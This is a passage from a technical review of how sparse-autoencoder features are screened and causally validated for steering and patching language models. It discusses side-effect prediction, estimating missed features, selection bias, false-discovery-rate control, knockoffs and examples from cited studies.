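If features with clear meanings were also the best for steering, researchers could screen features by interpretability. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested a related claim by comparing whole SAEs. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from example texts, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They averaged this score over each SAE's features and compared the result with the SAE's average steering score.

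Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298 (Kendall's τ), so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54), and had disappeared by 520 active features (τ = −0.22, not statistically significant). It was positive in four of the five SAE designs and negative in the fifth.

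These results may help in choosing an SAE, but they don't show which of its features to choose. An SAE could have a high average on both measures even if its most interpretable features were poor for steering. Arad and colleagues' results suggest this happens, because a feature that reliably detects "primary" is easy to describe.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also report that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes (τ = −0.07) once they select features by their effect on the model's predictions. But they measured steering here by the percentage improvement from selection, not by the final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the correlation could vanish even if interpretable SAEs still steered better after selection.

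### Predicting side effects before steering

In a June 2026 preprint, Duan tested whether statistics computed before steering can predict its side effects. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. For each feature, the passages included 16 that activated it strongly, 16 chosen at random and 16 on which it was weak or inactive.

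One outcome was stability, or how consistently the feature changes the model's output:

stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)| over the passages

where Δᵢ is the change in the logits on passage i and Δ̄ is the average change. It is 1 if steering moves the logits along the same line on every passage. A signed version drops the absolute value, so it also penalises a feature that pushes in opposite directions on different passages.

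The other outcome was collateral spread. Duan took a fixed panel of frequently active features in a later layer and counted how many changed by more than 0.05. Dividing this count by the size of the change in the logits gives the collateral per unit of effect, which avoids penalising a feature just for having a large effect.

The predictors came from the four families of easily computed statistics: decoder geometry (including crowding), activation statistics, co-activation and direct-logit footprint. Duan combined them using ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the coefficients small to limit overfitting. Duan fitted the regression on four fifths of the features and predicted outcomes for the remaining fifth, rotating until every feature had a prediction. The main version left out activation strength, to check that the predictions didn't depend on it. The table compares this version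 with predictions from firing frequency alone and from activation strength alone, using Spearman's correlation between predicted and measured outcomes.

| Model | Average gain over frequency | Average gain over activation strength | Correlation with signed stability | Correlation with number of later features disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-small | 0.390 | 0.249 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
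| Pythia-70M | 0.421 | 0.299 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.451 | 0.386 | 0.447 | 0.631 |

Firing frequency is a weak baseline because it predicts almost nothing. In GPT-2-small, its correlation was 0.12 with signed stability and zero with the number of disturbed features. On the five outcomes common to all four models, the average gains over frequency were 0.48 for Llama, 0.43 for Pythia, 0.36 for GPT-2 and 0.15 for Gemma. The models rank in the same order when each average covers all eight outcomes, although Llama's set of eight differs from the others.

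A correlation of 0.55 still misranks many features, so Duan also tested the predictions as a screen. Duan fitted the regression on some of the features and used it to rank the rest by predicted cleanliness, meaning high stability and low collateral per unit of effect. Duan then chose 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking, keeping predicted effect size similar between the two groups, and steered with them on new passages.

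| Model | Stability, top and bottom | Collateral per unit of effect, top and bottom | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral |

The screen worked for both outcomes only in GPT-2-small, where the collateral result is no longer significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections for multiple comparisons.

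Comparing the top group with the bottom group also overstates a screen's value, since a researcher without a screen would pick features at random. Duan also included random groups. In GPT-2-small, the top features were more stable than the random ones, but the difference in collateral (3.49 for the top group, 3.83 for the random group) was not statistically significant. In Gemma, collateral was 0.433 for the top group and 0.434 for the random group. The Gemma screen had identified some messy features to avoid, but the features it ranked highest were no cleaner than randomly chosen ones.

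The steering was also very gentle. In GPT-2-small, Pythia and Gemma, it changed the next-token probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.007 or less. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour steer much more strongly. For example, the first round of steering in the GPT-4o search used 40% of the typical length of an activation vector. Duan tried other strengths in GPT-2-small and found that the stability advantage held when the strength doubled, but the collateral advantage faded. It is therefore unclear whether features that steer cleanly at low strength also do so at high strength.

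### A procedure that transfers and a predictor that doesn't

The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small, it was decoder crowding, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features disturbed. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct-logit footprint predicted that number best, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest correlation (0.35) was between signed stability and the length of the encoder vector, the weights the SAE uses to detect the feature.

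Duan therefore distinguishes two kinds of transfer. In method-level transfer, the same procedure (measuring some features and learning to predict the rest) works in a new model. In mechanism-level transfer, a particular statistic, such as crowding, predicts side effects in every model. Results from the four models support method-level transfer to varying degrees and contradict mechanism-level transfer.

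A screen published for one model may not work on another. In GPT-2-small, a regression on crowding alone predicts the number of disturbed features with a correlation of 0.43, but in Pythia the correlation is −0.05, so crowding alone would not help a researcher avoid side effects there. Steering with 300 Pythia features and fitting a new regression on all the predictors raises the correlation to 0.61. With 48 passages per feature, this takes 14,400 steered forward passes, after which the regression can rank the rest of the dictionary without further steering.

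Even the procedure can fail to produce a useful shortlist when only the SAE changes, although its predictions across 300 features are still better than chance. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary of 128,000 features instead of 32,000. The average gain over frequency fell only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.420. But when Duan used the full set of predictors to choose features, the top and bottom groups no longer differed significantly on either main outcome. Choosing by direct-logit statistics alone gave a significant difference in stability, whereas with the smaller dictionary the benefit had been in collateral.

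### How hard does a feature need to be pushed?

*Look Before You Steer*, a 2026 workshop paper, combines several kinds of screen in one pipeline. It studies how strongly a researcher has to steer with a feature to make a model refuse. The researchers first ranked features by how much more often they were active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. They then steered with each one and dropped those that barely changed the next-token probabilities. This second filter resembles the output score, but it counts any change in the predictions, whichever words become more likely. Between 75 and 300 features remained, depending on the model and layer.

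For each feature, the researchers computed neighbour density, which is nearly the same as decoder crowding, from the 50 nearest directions. For causal validation, they steered with each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Validating 100 features required 80,000 answers for a single layer.

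Features in dense neighbourhoods needed less steering. Among the features that reached the threshold, the correlation between density and the required strength was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 and −0.51 in two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared in the deepest Gemma-2-2B layer, where strong steering often produced gibberish, and was about zero in Qwen3-8B.

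These correlations can help a researcher decide which features to try first, but not what strength to use. The geometric and co-activation statistics together explained at most 7% of the variation in the strength needed. There was little variation to explain, since in one layer 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The refusal counts were also rough, because the researchers used keywords to detect refusals and missed more than 40% of them in a check of 160 answers.

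The geometric statistics can be computed without steering, but the features had already passed a filter that requires it. The results therefore only show how well density ranks features that are related to refusal and can affect the output. In the whole dictionary, a crowded feature might have nothing to do with refusal, so the results may not apply there.

The likely explanation for the correlation also depends on the behaviour. Adding a feature's direction also adds some of every direction that overlaps with it, so if the neighbouring features also promote refusal, less of the direction is needed to cause it. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of the easily steered features aligned about 3.4 times as closely with the average direction of the selected refusal features as the neighbours of the others did.

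The same overlap could also give crowded features more side effects. Duan found that steering with them in GPT-2-small disturbed more features in later layers. *Look Before You Steer* leaves side effects to future work, so it doesn't show whether the features that produced refusals most easily also changed other behaviour. A researcher who ranks features by density to find those that need less steering strength may put the ones with the most side effects first.

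## What does a screen miss, and how can the misses be estimated?

To estimate what a screen misses, a researcher has to test candidates that the screen rejected, because validating only the top k candidates can't measure recall. They can test every rejected candidate if the model is small enough, but have to rely on a sample in a larger one.

### Testing every feature in a small model

In the single-author preprint *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested every active feature at one layer of Geneformer. This model was trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells, each represented as a list of genes ranked by activity. The layer's SAE has 4,608 features, of which 4,065 were active on at least 0.1% of the data. Kendiukhov ablated these 4,065 features one at a time in 20 cells and measured the change in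 every SAE feature at three later layers. An ablated feature has an edge to a later one if the later feature changes by more than half a standard deviation on average, and in the same direction in more than 70% of cells.

The experiment took 17.7 hours on a laptop. At that speed, testing 2.1 million features would take more than a year, even in a model as small as Geneformer.

In an earlier study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov traced only 30 features at each of four layers, those with the richest biological annotation. The genes tied to these features overlapped most strongly with known biological processes. Annotation requires no intervention in the model, so it served as a screen, and the exhaustive experiment shows how well it worked.

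Eight of the 20 features with the most edges had no annotation, so a screen that excluded unannotated features would have missed them. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence of systematic bias in the earlier selection. But 46% of all features in the dictionary had no annotation, so 20 features picked at random would include about nine without it. Whether a feature was annotated therefore predicted almost nothing about its connectivity.

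The comparison depends on the annotation rate. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a catalogue of features in Geneformer and another single-cell model, reports rates from 29% to 59%. If only 29% of the features at this layer had been annotated, 12 annotated features in the top 20 would have been about twice the expected number and would have suggested that the screen worked.

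Kendiukhov also reports a 27-fold increase in edges over the earlier study, from 52,116 to 1,393,850. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov counts 52,116 as the total for 30 features, but the earlier study reports it as the total for 120 features at four layers. The earlier study's per-layer counts also don't add up to 52,116. The table uses the count for layer 5, the layer both studies tested.

| Layer 5 of Geneformer | Earlier study | Exhaustive study |
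| --- | --- | --- |
| Features ablated | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges | 41,684 | 1,393,850 |
| Edges per feature | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per feature and later layer | 116 | 114 |

On these figures, the number of edges rose 33-fold while the number of features rose 135-fold. Edges per feature fell to a quarter because Kendiukhov measured a quarter as many later layers. For each later layer, the best-annotated features had about as many edges as the average feature, which also suggests that annotation was unrelated to connectivity.

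The different numbers of cells make this match less reliable. Kendiukhov suggests that using only 20 cells made small effects harder to detect and so lowered the count. Using so few cells may instead have raised the count, because the cut-off is a fixed effect size rather than a significance test. If the changes vary randomly around zero, the average over 20 cells will exceed half a standard deviation about 4% of the time, while the average over 200 almost never will. The three later layers together have 13,824 features, so a false-positive rate of even 1% would produce 138 of the average feature's 343 edges.

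The earlier selection probably contained none of the 20 most connected features. Its most connected feature had about 392 edges per later layer, while the 20th feature in the exhaustive ranking had 442. This isn't surprising, since 30 features picked at random from 4,065 would include at least one of the top 20 only about 14% of the time. With so few tests, a screen has to be much better than chance to find the top features, and annotation was no better than chance.

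Counting misses also requires setting a minimum effect size. Only eight of Geneformer's 4,065 features had no edges, while 72 had more than 1,000. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts time series, ablated 392 features one at a time, and every ablation made the forecasts worse. If any effect counts as causal, nearly every feature qualifies, and recall at k is roughly k divided by the size of the dictionary, however good the ranking is.

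A cut-off is more useful when a few effects are far larger than the rest. In one middle layer of Chronos, the largest effect was 30.5 times the median. In the final encoder layer, the largest effect was 3.9 times the median in a test of 64 features but only 1.03 times in a test of 200, so a screen had almost no top group to find. For a behaviour such as harmful advice, the cut-off should apply to each feature's effect on that behaviour. Kendiukhov's edges measure effects on other features, and a highly connected feature may have little influence on a particular output.

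### Testing a random sample of the rejects

Suppose a researcher validates 300 rejects chosen at random and none of them passes. If a share q of all rejects were causal, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/300 = 1%

One per cent of a dictionary of 2 million features is 20,000, so the screen could have missed as many as 20,000 causes. If 40 of the top 100 features had passed causal validation, recall could be anything from 0.2% to 100%.

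| Causal features among 2 million rejects | Chance that 300 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 200 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 280,000 |

A random sample can therefore show that missed causes aren't common, but it can't rule out a small number of them. In the GPT-4o search, Wang and colleagues ended with ten strong features. To be reasonably sure of detecting another 20 like them among the rejects, they would have needed 280,000 more steering tests, or about 67 million graded answers at 240 per test.

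Researchers who validate by patching can first exclude rejected features that have the same activation on both prompts. In the Gemma-2-2B example from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, that leaves at most 31,100 features. If 300 features sampled from these all fail the causal test, at most about 310 causal features remain, compared with about 4,300 if the sample came from all 425,984. This doesn't help researchers who validate by steering.

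A test that sometimes passes non-causal features can greatly inflate the estimate. If 1% of non-causal features pass by chance, 300 tests will produce about three false hits, which would imply 20,000 missed causal features in a dictionary that may contain none. The researcher should therefore repeat the test on new samples for any reject that passes. A test that misses causal features can make the estimate too low. If validation detects only half of the causal features and all 300 tested rejects fail, the upper bound is 2% instead of 1%.

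Some studies already include a suitable sample as a baseline. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares three rankings of features in models that control robots. It also draws a random sample of features that were active at least once but that none of the rankings selected. To estimate misses from such a baseline, a researcher would report how many of the random features passed causal validation, as well as their average effect.

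*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tests features selected for their role in learning from examples in a prompt. Ablating the selected features together cut accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the SAE and the task. As controls, the researchers ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. Ablating the selected set always cut accuracy more than ablating the random sets did on average. This is good evidence that the selected features mattered for more than their activity. It is weaker evidence about what the screen missed, because the matched features are not a random sample of the rejects, and an average over 20 sets can hide one set that contains an important missed feature.

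### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A uniform sample of the rejected features consists almost entirely of features ranked far below the cut-off. Suppose a researcher has tested the top 1,000 of 2 million features. A uniform sample of 300 from the rest would include, on average, only one or two of the next 9,000. But that range is a likely place for misses, since several of the strongest features in OpenAI's searches ranked in the hundreds and two were close to the cut-off of 1,000.

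In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the rejects by screen score and draws separately from each group. The estimated number of misses is

M = N₁(x₁/n₁) + N₂(x₂/n₂) + …

where N is the size of a group, n is the number tested and x is the number that passed. If the researcher tests 200 of the next 9,000 features and four pass, the estimate for that group is 180 missed causes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 450. Even 50 would mean that recall at 1,000 was no higher than 67%. A modest sample near the cut-off can therefore show that a screen has missed a lot, which is a good reason to validate more of the list.

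Showing that a screen has missed little is much harder. If all 200 features tested near the cut-off fail, at most about 135 of the 9,000 there are causal. But the other 100 tests cover nearly 2 million features, and if those all fail too, up to 60,000 causal features could remain, three times as many as if a uniform sample of 300 had all failed. The overall bound improves only if the researcher assumes that causal features become rarer further down the list. The estimate is also sensitive to single results, because one pass among those 100 tests would add about 20,000 features to M.

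The assumption is reasonable for some screens but not for attribution patching, whose worst misses can have estimates near zero. With attribution patching, it makes more sense to group candidates by why their estimates might be wrong. One way is to use Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which compares the curvature term with the original estimate. In their main experiments, it flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher could sample the flagged components much more heavily than the rest. The rest still need some tests, because correcting only the flagged estimates reduced the median error by just 10% to 30%.

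Guo and colleagues identify another group to sample, features that are inactive at the tokens the screen uses. They compared attribution over the whole text with the change predicted by a probe that reads activations only at the final token. The probe often predicted little or no change for features with non-negligible attribution, almost always because the feature was never active on the final token. A screen based on that token gives all these features a score of zero, however active they are earlier in the text. Researchers can list them from stored activations and sample them separately.

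### Patching the rejects in random groups

Testing rejects one at a time is inefficient when nearly all of them do nothing. Kramár and colleagues instead patch many at once and use statistics to separate their effects. Their diagnostic for AtP* puts an upper bound on the largest effect that any rejected component could have. It has five steps:

1. Rank all components with AtP* and set aside the top K (1,024 in the published results).
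2. Choose a pair of prompts and a random group of the remaining components, including each one with a small probability p, such as 1%.
3. Patch the whole group in one forward pass and record the effect on the output. Repeat this with many random groups.
4. For each component, subtract the average effect of the groups without it from the average effect of the groups with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
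5. Find the smallest effect size θ that the data can rule out for every component.

The last step uses a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups vary equally:

t = (θ − |i₊ − i₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Here i₊ is the average effect of the groups that contain the component, s₊ is the standard deviation of those effects and n₊ is the number of groups. i₋, s₋ and n₋ are the same quantities for groups without the component. The null hypothesis is that the component's effect is at least θ, and a large t is evidence against it. The researcher takes the highest p-value across all components and lowers θ until this value reaches the chosen limit, such as 1%. The researcher concludes that all effects are below θ only if the test rejects the null hypothesis for every component, so testing many components requires no correction.

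For example, suppose a researcher patches 10,000 groups and includes each component with a probability of 1%. A given component is then in about 100 groups. If the groups' effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the denominator is about 0.01. Suppose the average effect is 0.05 with the component and 0.02 without it, a difference of 0.03. At 99% confidence, the test requires a t of about 2.4, so the researcher can rule out an effect above 0.03 + 2.4 × 0.01 = 0.054. The bound for the whole set of rejects is the highest such value among its components.

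Every forward pass provides information about every component, so the method can cover far more rejects than testing them individually. It also bounds the size of the missed effects rather than the number of misses. If the assumptions hold and the bound θ is below the effect size that counts as causal, then at the chosen confidence, no single reject has an effect above that size. A random sample of 300 can't support that conclusion. But many components with effects below θ could still matter together.

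The diagnostic assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects, so if one member raises the output by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the two effects cancel. But the first component will be in many other groups without the second, and its effect will appear in the average. Cancellation therefore only makes the group results more variable, which raises the bound or requires more passes. With fixed groups, two components that cancel would stay together, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss both.

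Interactions are more serious because they can make the bound too low. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. Suppose a component has an effect of 0.10 when patched alone, but its interactions add up to −5 because other patches in a group make it matter less. With p = 1%, the estimate is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and more passes won't correct it. Kendiukhov found such interactions in Geneformer, where ablating several features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. A smaller p reduces the error but puts each component in fewer groups, so it takes more passes to get an equally tight bound.

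The diagnostic can also miss a component whose effects have opposite signs on different prompts, because it estimates the average signed effect. A component that adds 0.5 on half the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the other half appears to do nothing. Kramár and colleagues found that effects often cancel across prompts, which is why AtP* averages absolute values. Averaging can also hide a component that matters on only one prompt. An effect of 1.0 on one of the 120 indirect-object pairs averages to less than 0.01. Running the diagnostic on a single pair avoids both problems, but the result then applies only to that pair.

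The t-test also assumes that the group effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found that this was usually true. They suggest that a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the measured effects, may be more reliable but would take more compute.

They calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence and compared them with the true effects of components outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, the diagnostic found the largest missed component fairly early. In a test over many prompts, the screen had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as they patched more groups. That test took much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair, because each pass can use a different pair. For the 120 indirect-object pairs, verification alone would take about 123,000 passes.

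These tests covered attention components and neurons in Pythia models, not SAE features. The method should transfer most easily to patching or ablating features that are active on the prompts, with a continuous outcome such as the probability of an answer. It seems poorly suited to steering, because with 2 million features and p = 1%, steering with one group would add about 20,000 directions to the activations and probably turn the model's answers into gibberish. A researcher who validates by steering would still have to test the rejected features individually, and could miss a few rare causes.

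## How can selection be kept from inflating the confirmation?

In a long list of candidates, some will look effective by chance, and a screen will pass many of these on to validation. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them affects the behaviour under study. A screen that keeps every feature with a p-value below 0.01 will still keep about 164. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature has no effect.) If the researcher tests these on new data and accepts every result significant at the 5% level, about eight will pass. If the SAE also has 20 features that do affect the behaviour, and all of them pass both stages, the final list will have about 28 features, of which about 29% are false positives.

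Selection also exaggerates effect sizes, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and steering with any of 100 features leaves that rate unchanged. A researcher grades 100 completions per feature. By chance, the highest of the 100 measured rates will be about 18%, so the best feature seems to add 8 percentage points. On new completions, its rate should fall back to about 10%.

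Selection also inflates the measured effects of features whose effects are real. Suppose the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a feature's true effect is 4²/(4² + 3²), or 64%, of its measured effect. For a measured rise of 15 points, that is about 9.6 points. With 1,000 completions per feature instead of 100, the error falls to about 1 point and the best estimate is about 95% of the measured effect.

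Many pipelines select more than once. A researcher who steers with 100 features and reports the ten strongest has selected on the validation results, and choosing the best of several strengths for each feature adds another round of selection. The reported effects will then be too large even if the screen used separate data. The researcher can correct this by measuring the ten features again on new completions. Grading 1,000 completions for each takes no more compute than the first round of 100 features did.

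### Selecting and confirming on separate prompts

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans, which divide the brain into about 100,000 small volumes called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that selected and tested on the same data in a way that could bias the result. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that the papers' main claims are wrong, since many of the distortions may be small or affect only side results.

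The first demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows that researchers have to split the data before they select anything. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to pick voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, then split it, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when the team replaced the scans with random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object.

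Testing a different comparison from the one used for selection may not help either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected. Voxels in which noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected.

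A feature search can go wrong in a similar way if it reuses the baseline. Suppose a researcher collects harmful answers, picks the features that are most active in them, ablates those features and generates new answers to the same prompts. If the model answers these prompts harmfully 40% of the time, 60% of the new answers would be harmless even without the ablation. Because the original answers were all harmful, comparing the new answers with them will make the ablation look very effective. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the equivalent error with neurons. If researchers group neurons by their initial activity, those that started low will seem to have become more active. The feature researcher can avoid this error by comparing the ablated answers with new answers generated without the ablation.

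Testing a feature on new answers to the same prompts still leaves bias from the choice of prompts. A feature may steer well only on the questions used to select it, so the confirmation needs different questions. Paraphrases of the old questions don't properly separate selection from confirmation. Duan's test of predicted side effects on new passages does. A stronger split is to find features in one dataset and steer on another, which *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* describes as straightforward.

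Researchers with little data can use cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data for testing in each round until all of it has been used. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection has to be redone from scratch in every round. Different rounds may then select different features, so the result measures how well the selection procedure works rather than any particular feature.

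### Correcting for the number of tests

Separate prompts make each p-value accurate, but about eight of the 164 ineffective features will still pass at the 5% level. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. For m tests and a target rate q, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

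pᵢ ≤ q × i/m

All features up to that rank pass. Here are ten invented p-values with q = 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.035 | no | no |
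| 8 | 0.32 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.050 | no | no |

The fourth feature is the last within its limit, so the top four pass, including the third, which missed its own limit. Six would have passed without correction, and two with Bonferroni's correction. In the example with 164 ineffective features, the procedure reduces the chance of any false positive to 5%. If the 20 real causes are also on the list and have very small p-values, about one ineffective feature will also pass.

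The correction fails if the screen used the same test on the same data. All 164 survivors then have p-values below 0.01, under the final limit of 0.05, so the procedure passes all of them. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) gives the general condition that a filter has to remove ineffective candidates with equal probability across the whole range of p-values. A researcher who can't meet this condition has to set m to the full 16,384.

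The tests are also related, because researchers often compare every steered feature with the same set of unsteered completions. If that set happens to contain unusually few harmful answers, every feature will look better. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under some kinds of positive dependence, but the false positives may then cluster. A stricter version, valid under any dependence, divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. Only the first feature in the table would pass it.

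Some studies estimate p-values by comparing a feature with randomly chosen controls. With n controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A single feature out of 164 needs a p-value of about 0.0003 to pass the procedure on its own, and reaching that value takes about 3,300 controls.

### Screens that can share data with the validation

Screening and validation can use the same data if, for features with no effect, the screen's score is unrelated to the validation result. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) worked out this condition for gene studies in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*. For features with real effects, the score and the result should be related, because otherwise the screen discards these features as readily as those with no effect.

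Bourgon and colleagues' main example compares the activity of 12,625 genes in two groups of leukaemia patients, 37 with a particular mutation and 42 without. They calculated each gene's variance across all the patients, ignoring the groups, and dropped the genes that varied least. They then tested the remaining genes for a difference between the groups. This produced up to 50% more discoveries than testing every gene, because the multiple-testing correction covered fewer tests. Dropping half the genes at random cut the number of discoveries by about half. Filtering on average activity is just as valid statistically, but it lost discoveries once they removed more than a quarter of the genes.

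Hackstadt and Hess (2009), in *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis*, also found consistent gains from a variance filter in three case studies. Part of the reason may be that some candidates have no chance of passing the test. *RNA-Seq workflow* gives the example of genes with such low counts that noise would hide any real difference. Similarly, ablating SAE features that hardly ever fire on the test texts can change very little. A researcher can drop these features based on their firing frequency over all the texts without biasing the later test.

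A filter that looks reasonable can still break the condition. A researcher looking for features that differ between harmful and harmless answers might first keep those with a high average activation in at least one of the two sets. Bourgon and colleagues show that this kind of filter produces excess false positives. Suppose no feature truly differs between the sets, the averages have normally distributed errors, and the cut-off is two standard errors above the true average. The filter then keeps 4.5% of the features, and about 35% of those will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Many passed the filter because one of their averages was high by chance, which also makes the two sets look different.

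By this reasoning, an activation-difference screen can share prompts with a steering test. If steering with a feature never changes the model's answers, any gap between the steered and unsteered completions comes from random sampling, which the stored activations can't predict. Sharing prompts is riskier with an attribution screen, because a feature may help on some prompts and hurt on others, with an average effect of zero. Attribution estimates the effect on the prompts used, so it will favour features that happen to help on those. Ablation on the same prompts will then confirm an effect that is real there but doesn't extend to others.

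### Comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate for SAE features without calculating p-values. The method, Model-X knockoffs, gives each feature a knockoff, which is a synthetic column of activations. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. If a feature predicts the label no better than its knockoff does, there is no reason to select it. The procedure has four steps:

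1. Record the features' activations on labelled texts and generate a knockoff for each feature.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the label from all the features and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the feature's coefficient and β̃ is its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

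If a feature adds no information about the label, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries. If W is at least 0.5 for 40 features and −0.5 or lower for three, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations requires more texts than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 10%, 129 of them passed. Filtering by activation didn't bias the selection, because it ignored the labels, but it left 98% of the dictionary untested.

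Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because an informative feature can fail the test when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The method tests what each feature adds to the other 511, so if the SAE has split one concept between two features, each can make the other look unnecessary.

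The guarantee for the 129 depends on how closely the knockoffs match the features. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. A real feature and its knockoff are not fully interchangeable, so the actual false discovery rate could be above 10%.

As further evidence of real signal, Enkhbayar reports that the regression correctly classified 77.4% of the sentences used to fit it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn about this kind of circularity. Enkhbayar describes the regression as using all 1,024 columns in one place and only the selected features in another. Even if the labels were random, an unpenalised linear classifier would get about 72% of 4,096 training examples right with 1,024 columns, and about 57% with 129 columns chosen in advance. Accuracy on new sentences would have been much better evidence.

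Even with perfect knockoffs, the method establishes association, not causation, because the labels describe the reviews rather than the model's output. Enkhbayar acknowledges this limit and suggests following the selection with interventions.

### Candidate, validated and causal features

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* combines separate data with checks for misleading associations. The model it studies, PolarBERT, takes in light pulses recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice and estimates the direction a neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the vector that summarises each event. They looked mainly for features that distinguish clean events from those dominated by auxiliary pulses, which are more likely to be noise.

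They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets: 75% for training the SAE, 10% for choosing its settings, 7% for discovery, 6% for confirmation and 2% for interventions. They fixed the rules for each stage before evaluating it on held-out events. A feature can reach three statuses:

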